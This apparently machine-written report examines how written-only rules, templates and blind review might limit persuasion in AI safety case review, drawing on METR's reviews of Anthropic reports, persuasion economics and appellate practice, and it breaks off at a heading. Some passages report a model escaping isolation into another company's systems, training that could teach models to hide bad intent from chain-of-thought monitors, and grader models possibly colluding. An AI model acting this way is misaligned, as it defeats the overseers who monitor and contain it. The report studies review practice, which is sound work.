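# Written submissions, fixed formats and blind review as limits on persuasion in safety case review

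## Safety case review and who argues in it

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and in the past few years some have begun to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A reviewer reads the case, and then the reviewer or someone else decides whether the system goes ahead.

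Safety case reviewers must assess arguments from people who want a particular answer and usually know the subject better than they do. Courts, journals and regulators have long had the same problem, and have responded partly by restricting how arguments reach them. They take evidence in writing, limit or drop oral argument, impose templates and hide authors' names. It is unclear how much these restrictions help in court, and even less clear whether they would help with AI. That depends on what kind of document a safety case is and on who talks to whom during its review.

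### Claim, argument and evidence

The formal safety case entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from a safety engineering perspective. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, a system traditionally counted as safe if it was built to specified design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to work out whether their plants were safe, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that it has met it. The system counts as unsafe until that argument is convincing.

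A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe, and under what conditions. The evidence is whatever the company has measured, tested or recorded. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

In a safety case for a jet engine, one claim might be that the engine will not endanger the aircraft if it swallows a bird on take-off. The evidence is a test in which engineers fire a bird into a running engine and record what happens. Engineers must then argue that a bird of that weight and speed can stand in for the birds the aircraft will meet, and that the engine on the test stand matches the ones on the wing. If the test bird was too small, the case can fail even though the engine passed the test.

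Feakins and colleagues use the example of bird strikes to argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the bird-strike test is one step among many. They think AI developers rely too much on testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong. They also found a published AI framework in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

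AI safety cases rely heavily on argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. Its claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outsiders who attacked the system. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and once those gains are used up the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. No test measures a probability of one in ten million, so a reviewer's confidence in the claim has to come through the argument that connects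 the test results to it.

### Why a safety case is also advocacy

The British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted for AI, requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". A reader can find an argument compelling even if it is invalid. The author of a safety case wants permission to do something, often with a lot of money at stake.

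Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case needs an argument that the information in it suffices, not just a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. They see the main benefit in making that argument explicit, because an explicit argument is easier to attack than an implicit one. But the person who makes the argument also chooses which tests to run, which results to put first and how to word them. Even when acting in good faith, that person is an advocate, like a lawyer filing a brief or a scientist submitting a paper, and the reviewer should read the safety case with that in mind.

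A small example shows how this works among people who appear to be trying to be honest. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because the model could not yet replace a junior researcher. The main support for that claim was a staff survey in which 0 of 16 participants thought the model could do so within three months, given better tooling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and compared the survey result with Anthropic's own technical documentation (METR, 2026). Three of the 16 had originally said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, and all of them changed their answers.

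The figure of 0 of 16 was true, but METR judged that the phrasing "somewhat overstates the results". It added that the follow-up might itself have pressured people to change their minds, though it was very unsure how much. METR rated this a minor issue. It is a mild case of selective disclosure, which means presenting true and favourable evidence while leaving out the rest. METR caught it because the omitted evidence was in another public document.

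Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for what Feakins and colleagues describe as the result of a safety case becoming a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

### Advocates and reviewers in late 2026

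Developers write their own safety cases but mostly call them something else, such as risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued on the company's behalf that its deployed models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk, and two other named researchers wrote an internal review. By August 2026 the format had grown considerably. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment alone, several with subclaims, ranging from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to a claim that the list of threats is sufficient.

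AI systems now take part on both sides of safety case review. The August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so a model from the family being assessed is also one of the reviewers. Models also help produce the evidence. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic set traps to test whether the model would overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself, and an earlier Claude model did most of the grading. METR recommended using several different models for important checks of this kind, with humans verifying their judgments, since a single AI system might miss something important or collude. An AI system that drafts or defends a safety case is also an advocate, whatever its goals, if any. People who work with Claude all day probably use it to help write long reports, and readers can't tell which sentences a model supplied.

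A safety case's first reviewers are usually colleagues of the people who wrote it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find flaws, did the internal review of the 2025 pilot.

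Government institutes are less directly involved. In 2024, AISI set out to work on "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, and to look for weaknesses in them. It advises and tests but does not license models. The European Commission's AI Office does have actual powers, which are described below.

The most prominent outside assessor is METR, which has published reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. Outside researchers have also reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators, and announces that a METR team has started to receive "employee-like access".

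### What passes between them

In this report, an argument's channel is the form in which it reaches a reviewer. Channels include documents, raw data or access to the model, written questions and answers, and meetings. Current practices differ a lot in which channels are open and who can open them.

OpenAI is the least settled case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according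 to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company had tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The reviewers in that process are colleagues of the advocates, so they can presumably use any channel, including reading the document, querying the data or walking over to someone's desk. Outsiders mainly have the system itself to examine. Third parties test OpenAI's most capable models before release, and METR's *Updates* record that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. That work is valuable, but it is different from reading the company's argument and saying where it fails.

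Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better documented, because METR publishes an appendix on how each of its two sabotage reviews went. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), all four channels were open to some degree. A small METR team received the unredacted report in August 2025, along with a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. The two sides shared a Slack channel. METR sent written questions, and Anthropic answered some in writing and some on calls.

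METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a fixed list of assumptions that its assessment would rely on, and asked the company to confirm or decline to confirm each one with a brief explanation. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed only one such interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The most instructive item on the checklist concerned chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training has rewarded the model for keeping those signs out of its reasoning, the model may have learned to hide bad intent, which would make monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure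 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only the document and could not ask questions would have seen either the first answer or no answer at all.

The exchange also changed METR's review. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 and 3. The drop seems to come mostly from improvements to the report rather than from Anthropic talking METR out of its objections, since METR states that the published report addressed many of the issues it had raised, and readers can check the text. But METR also notes that Anthropic dealt with some points verbally or in other private communication, and readers have to take METR's word on those.

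This is easier to see in the March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, because METR published both its assessment of the report as first received and an updated one. This time, METR and Anthropic exchanged information through the unredacted draft and other materials, Slack, and comments in the shared document. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and described the changes to its assessment as mostly subtractive. Some other objections are labelled "Issue resolved by private correspondence". In one of them, METR had wanted to know why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation was not made public.

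Private correspondence did not always help the advocate. Anthropic volunteered that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught. METR concluded in its summary that the risk was very low but not negligible, and that several subclaims were weak as they stood. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incident, which is evidence independent of Anthropic's argument.

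Access has since varied from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal version of the August 2026 report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came two weeks later and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different sections and different risks, so comparing them can't show how access affects a review. A friendly working relationship doesn't guarantee a favorable verdict either. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which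 also drew on non-public materials, concluded that an earlier report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report is a safety case, since it must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the company's risk assessment for models under the Act. The assessment covers external releases and, for the risk that a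 model circumvents oversight, some internal use.

The other channels exist in Europe too, but there the reviewer decides whether to use them. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand further information in writing, open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and require access to the model for its own evaluation. METR, by contrast, had its Slack channel and interviews because Anthropic agreed to them.

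### Three families of restriction

A channel restriction is a rule on the form of an argument that leaves the advocate free to choose its content. Such rules come in three families:

- Written-only rules confine the advocate to text and shut out speech and live exchange.
- Fixed-format rules dictate the shape of the text, through length limits, mandatory fields or a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).
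- Blinding keeps the reviewer from learning who wrote the argument.

AI safety review currently makes very little use of written-only submissions, fixed formats or blind review. Anthropic argued under its own name in free text of any length, and answered objections in chat and on calls. METR's checklist is a small example of a fixed format. The October 2026 review was in effect written-only, but only because the reviewers had agreed to their terms before the deeper access existed, and they expect different terms in future. Unlike a court that drops oral argument, AI safety review is moving towards more channels of communication, and Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company itself understands.

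The existing formal limits mostly restrict what the reviewer may publish, and these rules don't affect the arguments submitted to the reviewer. Anthropic could veto publication of the March 2026 review and redact parts of it, and it held the same rights over the October review. METR reports that these powers changed none of its conclusions, and it wants to remove the general veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot across several companies, participants had no right to approve the industry-level text.

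Rules about who hears an argument or who answers it are separate from limits on its form, and they may well matter more. A court can add judges to a panel, a journal can pick referees from a rival school, and a regulator can appoint someone to argue the other side. Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate is a rule of this kind, and so is its use of an in-house stress-testing team. Either kind of rule can exist without the other. An independent panel can still hear the case over a long series of friendly calls, and a reviewer on the developer's payroll can receive nothing but an anonymous form.

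## What restricting the form of argument can and cannot remove

The idea that a court should control how people argue before it dates back at least to the fourth century BC. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle complained that the handbooks teachers of public speaking wrote on how to win a lawsuit contained almost nothing about proof and a great deal about stirring up prejudice, pity and anger. Those feelings influence the judge but have no bearing on whether the defendant did it, and Aristotle thought that one "might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it".

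Aristotle cited the Areopagus, which tried intentional homicide in Athens, as a better court because it forbade litigants to speak outside the subject. He wrote that if every court had that rule, the writers of rhetoric handbooks would have nothing to say.

### The Areopagus rule in practice

No surviving source lists everything that counted as irrelevant. Lanni (2000), in *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria*, infers from the speeches that litigants could not recite their services to the city or attack an opponent's character. Pollux, a later writer, says that emotional appeals and even introductions were also forbidden.

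It is less clear how the rules were enforced. The satirist Lucian, writing centuries later, describes a herald who silenced anyone trying to win the court's favor. He also says the judges sat at night, in the dark, so that they would attend to what was said and not to who was speaking. Lanni doubts that the court ever sat in the dark, but the account shows that the idea of blind review existed by Lucian's time.

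Litigants mostly followed the rule. In the six surviving speeches written for the homicide courts, speakers bring up character in only three passages, and in two of those they stop themselves. One man sneers at his opponent's record as a soldier, then says he could add much more but the court does not allow it. Lanni compares this to a modern trial lawyer who deliberately mentions inadmissible evidence, knowing that the jury will hear it before the judge tells them to disregard it. By contrast, in a killing tried before one of the popular courts, which had mass juries, the prosecutor spent six sections of his speech on the defendant's slave ancestry, his adulteries and his three criminal brothers.

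Litigants still pleaded for pity in the homicide courts. Lanni suggests that the judges may have found these pleas less offensive than slander and allowed them.

Six speeches are little evidence, and the rule was not the only thing that set the Areopagus apart. Its judges were former magistrates who served for life, with a median age in the fifties, and speakers might well have behaved better in front of them even without the rule. Historians also disagree about how unusual the court was. According to one ancient source, litigants in private cases before the popular courts also swore to keep to the point, but Lanni finds no trace of that oath in the surviving speeches. Harris, another historian of Athenian law, has a more favorable view of the popular courts and cites Rhodes (2004), *Keeping to the point*, for the finding that Athenian litigants in general tried to stick to the subject. If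 Rhodes is right, the rule made less difference than its admirers thought.

Even perfect obedience to the rule against irrelevance would leave room for one-sided argument. Dow (2010), in *Aristotle on the Centrality of Proof to Rhetoric*, argues that Aristotle set a very demanding standard, by which speakers exercise skill in rhetoric only when they give listeners proper grounds for conviction, and not when they win by irrelevance. As Dow points out, a speaker can meet even this standard with a hopeless case by finding the one consideration in its favour, presenting it skilfully, and leaving out everything that outweighs it. The herald who enforced the rule would have had no reason to interrupt, because everything the speaker said would be true and relevant.

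### Four carriers of persuasion

An advocate can move a reviewer in four ways, and it helps to keep them apart because different restrictions act on different ones. Call them carriers:

- Cues of delivery are voice, pace, gesture and visible confidence.
- Cues of identity are the advocate's name, employer and reputation.
- Wording and order cover everything about how the text puts its points, including which one comes first.
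- The choice of evidence covers which tests the advocate runs and which results the reviewer gets to see.

The division is close to one Aristotle used. In the third book of the Rhetoric, he treats the facts, the language, the arrangement and the delivery separately. He considered delivery an unworthy subject but discussed it because of "the defects of our hearers". Elsewhere he called the speaker's character almost the most effective means of persuasion. He wanted that effect to come from the speech itself, not from what people already thought of the speaker. Journals achieve roughly this by hiding authors' names.

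The table shows how each restriction affects each carrier. GSN and CAE both set out a safety argument as claims linked to the evidence for them.

| Restriction | Delivery | Identity | Wording and order | Choice of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written submissions only | Removed | Voice and appearance removed, name left | Untouched | Untouched |
| Length limits | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched, with more left out |
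| Templates with mandatory fields | Untouched if there is also a hearing | Untouched | Order fixed, wording reduced | Reduced where a field demands a particular item |
| GSN or CAE | Untouched if there is also a hearing | Untouched | Order fixed, wording reduced | Untouched |
| Hiding authors' names | Untouched | Removed, unless the content gives the author away | Untouched | Untouched |

Removing one means of persuasion can give another more influence. Aristotle noticed that written speeches owe more to their wording than to their thought, so a reviewer who accepts only written submissions to avoid being swayed by a speaker's voice may be swayed by the prose instead. A length limit cuts the number of words, but the advocate decides what to leave out.

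Hardly anything in the last column changes. A reviewer cannot abolish the choice of evidence the way a court can abolish speeches, because somebody has to decide which tests to run.

### What an honest advocate can do to a rational reviewer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much an advocate could gain from that choice alone, with the other three carriers gone. It considers what looks like the least promising case for the advocate, a reviewer who makes no errors of reasoning and knows exactly what the advocate is doing.

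Their example has a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. He must then report the full outcome, whatever it is.

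The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation and convicts the guilty 30 percent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees that result works out that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

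She also gains nothing from the investigation, because her verdict is right 70 times in 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

A rational judge cannot protect herself, because Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after the evidence average out to the belief she started with. In the example, she ends up at 0.5 six times in ten and at 0 four times in ten, which averages to 0.3. Evidence that lowers her belief in guilt does not hurt the prosecutor's case, since she was going to acquit anyway. He therefore arranges for unfavorable evidence to appear only when the defendant is certainly innocent, and for all other evidence to raise her belief just enough to convict.

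The same example works with a developer in the prosecutor's place. The reviewer thinks a system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and will approve it at 90 percent or more. Of 30 such systems, 18 are safe and 12 are not. The developer designs a test that all 18 safe systems and 2 of the unsafe ones pass. Since 18 of the 20 systems that pass are safe, a pass leaves the reviewer exactly 90 percent confident, and the reviewer approves.

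The developer wins approval 20 times in 30, compared with 18 times in 30 under a perfect test, and an unsafe system is approved one time in six. In general, with a prior of *p* and a bar of *t*, the developer can win approval with probability *p*/*t*, which here is 0.6/0.9.

Nobody in this example lied, exaggerated or raised their voice, and the developer could have submitted the result anonymously, in writing, on a one-line form. If 0.9 is the reviewer's break-even point, one unsafe approval does as much harm as nine safe ones do good. The 2 unsafe approvals then cancel out the 18 safe ones, and by the reviewer's own standards, rejecting all 30 systems without reviewing them would have been just as good.

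The trick works only on a reviewer who would otherwise say no. A reviewer who starts with a 0.95 probability that the system is safe will approve it without any evidence, so the developer can only lose by running an informative test.

### Commitment and full reporting

The result assumes that the developer commits to a test design the reviewer can see and then reports the outcome in full. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend these assumptions for some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical researchers must register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it.

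Real AI developers have more freedom than the developer in the model, who cannot revisit a measurement after seeing the result. Anthropic did so when it went back to the five dissenters in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

The extra freedom to hide results, or to say anything at all, does not help an advocate against a rational reviewer, because the reviewer believes such an advocate less. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the advocate gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same starting beliefs and preferences. The developer therefore cannot do better than two times in three, however eloquent it is and whatever channel it uses.

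*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an intermediate case, in which the sender can sometimes replace the official report with its own message and the receiver cannot tell when this has happened. In the safety example, if the chance that the developer will overwrite the test result with a pass is above one in six, even a perfect test cannot raise the reviewer's confidence to 0.9, and no system gets approved. Below one in six, the developer can still win approval two times in three, but it has to use a stricter test to offset the reviewer's doubt about the report. A developer that is not fully trusted therefore has a self-interested reason to let someone else run the tests.

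The ceiling holds only if the reviewer reasons correctly and knows how good the test is. A reviewer who is swayed by a confident voice, or who assumes that the test catches every unsafe system, can approve far more than two in three. Restrictions on form might bring this reviewer's decisions closer to a rational reviewer's. They can't help the rational reviewer, who already ignores the cues and still passes one unsafe system in six.

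A higher bar would help both kinds of reviewer. If the reviewer announces that it will accept only a 0.99 probability of safety, the developer's best test passes about one in 66 unsafe systems, and the reviewer gets roughly nine-tenths of the value of a perfect test. This bar is hard to stick to because sooner or later a developer will present a case that supports a probability of only 0.95, which the reviewer has promised to reject but would, by its own standards, prefer to accept.

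### Rules on which evidence counts

The advocate moves first in the prosecutor's story, but in a series of papers by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, the listener does, by deciding in advance what will count as persuasive. The listener can do better under this arrangement.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give an example that translates easily into a safety review. A developer has five test results, each favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, independently of the others. The reviewer wants to approve the system if at least three are favourable. The developer knows all five and can prove any favourable one, but the reviewer has time to look at only two. Of the 32 possible combinations of results, 16 deserve approval.

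The obvious rule, approving any developer who can show two favourable results, leads the reviewer to the wrong decision in 10 of 32 cases. Every deserving developer can meet it, but so can the undeserving developers in the ten combinations with exactly two favourable results.

Suppose the reviewer numbers the tests and requires two neighbouring favourable results, such as 2 and 3. Only four of the ten undeserving pairs are neighbours, so the reviewer wrongly accepts four cases. The reviewer also wrongly rejects a deserving developer whose favourable results are 1, 3 and 5, since no two of these are neighbours, which brings the total to five errors.

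The reviewer can do slightly better by putting tests 1, 2 and 3 in one group and tests 4 and 5 in another, then asking for two favourable results from the same group. Anyone with three favourable results must have at least two in one group, so every deserving developer still passes. An undeserving developer passes only if its only favourable results are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

| Rule for approval | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Errors out of 32 |
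|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Any two favourable results | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring results | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two results from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Every rule produces at least four errors. Whatever a developer with favourable results 1, 2 and 3 can show, a developer with only two of those results could also show. The reviewer must therefore either reject the deserving developer or approve at least one of the three undeserving ones. The same dilemma arises for each of the ten combinations of exactly three favourable results. Wrongly rejecting a developer with three favourable results covers one dilemma, while wrongly approving a developer with two covers three, because each pair of results belongs to three of the ten combinations. Three errors can therefore cover at most nine of the ten dilemmas. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that deciding by lottery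 would not help.

The best rule rejects a developer who shows favourable results on tests 1 and 4, even though, taken at face value, those results leave a seven in eight chance that at least one of the other three is favourable too. A developer with a third favourable result would have had a matching pair and shown that instead, so showing 1 and 4 implies that the other three results are unfavourable.

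For the same reason, the reviewer does not want to break the rule afterwards, unlike the reviewer who promised to hold out for 0.99. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this for any problem of this type with finitely many combinations and only two options, yes and no. The result can fail with three options. Safety reviewers often have a third, such as a limited release, so they may need something to hold them to their rules.

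In the model, reviewers decide worse when they hear less. A reviewer with time for three results would ask for three and never make a mistake. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats the limit as the result of a shortage of time and looks for the best rule within it. A limit of two results leaves ten errors on its own, but specifying which two results count reduces the number to four.

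### Checking and answering back

Reviewers can also check what they hear. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a listener who can verify only one of two facts. Suppose a system has two scores between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, and the reviewer wants to approve it if the scores add up to at least 1. A reviewer who ignores the developer and approves the system if the first score is at least one half will be wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the developer choose which score to show, with the same threshold, gives the same error rate. If the developer chooses and the threshold rises to two-thirds, the error rate falls to one in six, and no other rule does better. The reviewer should therefore let advocates choose their best evidence but set a higher threshold for accepting it.

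Random checks can sometimes reduce errors further. Suppose a system should pass at least two of three tests, and the reviewer can verify only one. The best rule without random checks gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. If the developer must first name two tests that the system passed, and the reviewer then verifies one of them at random, the error rate falls to three in sixteen. METR's request to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers was a somewhat similar check.

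The 2001 paper adds an opponent but keeps the same five facts, of which the listener still hears only two. When a single advocate presents both, the best rule leads to the wrong decision in four of the 32 cases, as before. When two opposed advocates present one fact each at the same moment, the best rule leaves five errors. When one advocate speaks and the other then replies, it leaves three. An opponent is useful here only if they hear the argument before answering it, and even then they prevent only one error.

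The rule that achieves this looks arbitrary. For example, if the first advocate presents fact 1, only fact 2 counts as a rebuttal, even though facts 3, 4 and 5 carry the same weight as the first two. However, people may judge rebuttals by a similar rule. Glazer and Rubinstein told 58 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. Their opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 percent chose Wednesday. The sample is small, and Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more experiments before calling this an established fact.

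All these rules take the facts as given: there are five independent results, everyone knows what the five tests are, and the advocate can hide an unfavourable result but cannot fake a favourable one. An AI developer that designs its own evaluations is first in the prosecutor's position, because it chooses what evidence to generate before it argues from that evidence. It can choose tests that most systems would pass, or make tests 1 and 2 near copies of each other, and still comply fully with a rule that requires two results from the same group. A reviewer could name the tests in advance or run them, but that goes well beyond restricting the form of the argument.

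## Limits on oral argument in appellate courts

The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's models restricts argument because time is short. American appeals courts have restricted oral argument for the same reason. Over two centuries, it has gone from being the main part of an appeal to being absent from most appeals.

The party that lost in the lower court files a brief, a written argument about what that court got wrong. The other side files a brief in answer, and both must keep to a word limit. The judges, usually three of them, also have the record, which holds the documents, exhibits and testimony from the court below. They hear no witnesses and generally take no new evidence. If they hold a hearing at all, the lawyers argue and the judges interrupt them with questions.

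Appeals courts can skip oral argument partly because both sides have usually had a chance to present evidence and challenge the other side's in the lower court. In a safety case, by contrast, the developer ran most of the tests, and no opponent added anything to the file.

### How the hearing shrank

The Supreme Court heard six days of argument in *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 and did not formally require briefs until two years later (Corley and Feldman, *Does Quality Matter?*, 2023). *When Is Oral Argument Important?* (Duvall, 2007) lists the cuts that followed. The Court limited each lawyer to two hours in 1849, reduced that to between 45 and 90 minutes a side in 1911, and made further cuts in 1931. Each side now gets half an hour. The federal appeals courts below it typically allow ten to fifteen minutes. The usual explanation for the cuts is that the justices had too many cases, not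 that they worried about being swayed.

The Supreme Court still holds hearings in most of the cases it takes up, but it takes up very few. It decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The appeals courts decide more than 20,000 appeals a year on the merits, and Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure tells them when they may do so without a hearing. Three judges must examine the briefs and the record and agree unanimously that argument is unnecessary, for one of three reasons:

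- the appeal is frivolous;
- earlier decisions have already settled the issue that decides it;
- the papers present the facts and arguments adequately, and a hearing would not significantly help the judges decide.

Under the rule, a hearing is the default, and any one of the three judges can insist on it. But the third reason is open to broad interpretation, and most appeals are now decided without argument. In the year to September 2025, the courts heard argument in 5,798 of 24,318 appeals, or 23.8 percent, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table B-10. U.S. Courts of Appeals*. The share ranged from 9.7 percent in the Third Circuit to 50.8 percent in the Second, although both apply the same rule. A trade-press article, *In federal appellate courts, pen is mightier than spoken word* (2018), gives the national figure as 40 percent in 1997 and about 20 percent in 2017.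 The figure has risen slightly since then, and the Administrative Office put it at 21.9 percent in 2023.

Some of the long decline in oral argument probably comes from a change in who appeals. In 2014, people without a lawyer, many of them prisoners, brought nearly half of the appeals, according to the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers' *Oral Argument Task Force Report* (2015). Courts heard argument in 3 percent of those appeals and in 40 percent of the rest. The Academy, which wants more hearings, still considers the decline real but warns that changes in the caseload and in record-keeping make it hard to measure.

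### Justice Blackmun's grades

Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, graded the lawyers who argued in front of him. He used letters at first, then a 100-point scale, then an 8-point scale. He gave John Roberts, the future Chief Justice, a 6 in one case and wrote "better than usual". Roberts's average was 4.8, about the same as everyone else's.

Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2007), in *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, used these grades to test whether better argument wins votes. They drew a random sample of 539 cases, converted the three grading scales to a common one and subtracted one side's grade from the other's. They then compared the difference with 3,421 votes by the other justices, leaving out Blackmun's because he might have given higher grades to the side he already meant to support.

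With both lawyers at their typical level, a justice had a 59.2 percent chance of voting to reverse the lower court. If the lawyer asking for reversal did better by one standard deviation, the chance rose to 65.0 percent. It ranged from 32.9 to 81.4 percent at the extremes of the data, but these are more than four standard deviations from the average, so hardly any real case looks like that. The six-point difference is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary good performance.

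The cause of the difference is much harder to establish. A lawyer with a strong case can answer questions more easily, and will look better to Blackmun and win more votes from his colleagues even if the hearing changes nobody's mind. Leaving out Blackmun's votes does not solve this problem, because all the justices are looking at the same case. Good lawyers can also choose stronger cases. The Solicitor General's office, which argues for the federal government, earned some of the highest grades, and it has a large say in which of the government's defeats to appeal. Johnson and colleagues control for whether a lawyer came from that office, but this does not measure how strong each case was.

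They did look for a measure of case strength. They reasoned that when the justices vote unanimously to hear an appeal, the party appealing probably has a good case. But those parties did not win more often, so a unanimous vote is probably not a measure of case strength. Their lawyers did not get higher grades either, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that grades don't depend on the strength of the case.

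Johnson and colleagues also concede that the grades may partly reflect the briefs, since a lawyer who argues well probably writes well. Corley and Feldman tested this by scoring the prose of the briefs in 489 of the same cases with BriefCatch, a commercial editing program for lawyers. They found no detectable relationship between that score and the votes, but the votes were related to the number of Supreme Court precedents each side cited and to Blackmun's grades. In their model, the chance of a vote for the appealing party was 48 percent when its lawyer was graded lower than the opponent by about one standard deviation, and 74 percent when its lawyer was graded higher by the same amount.

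Corley and Feldman take this as a sign that justices respond to substance more than style. If they are right, confining advocates to writing would not simply replace the influence of a persuasive voice with that of polished prose. But the evidence is thin. Most of the briefs scored within a few points of 74 out of 100, so the justices had little difference in quality to react to, and the editing program that scored them may not measure what persuades a judge. The result for precedents is also weak evidence, because a side with more law in its favour has more to cite.

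It is also unclear what Blackmun was grading. Johnson and colleagues found that 95 percent of the sentences in his notes on 70 cases were about the substance of the argument. But people write down what they think matters, and a confident manner can raise a grade without appearing in the notes. The same correlation would appear whether the grades measured substance or manner, so we can't use it to determine whether a court that cancels its hearings loses information or a distraction.

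### What judges say changes their minds

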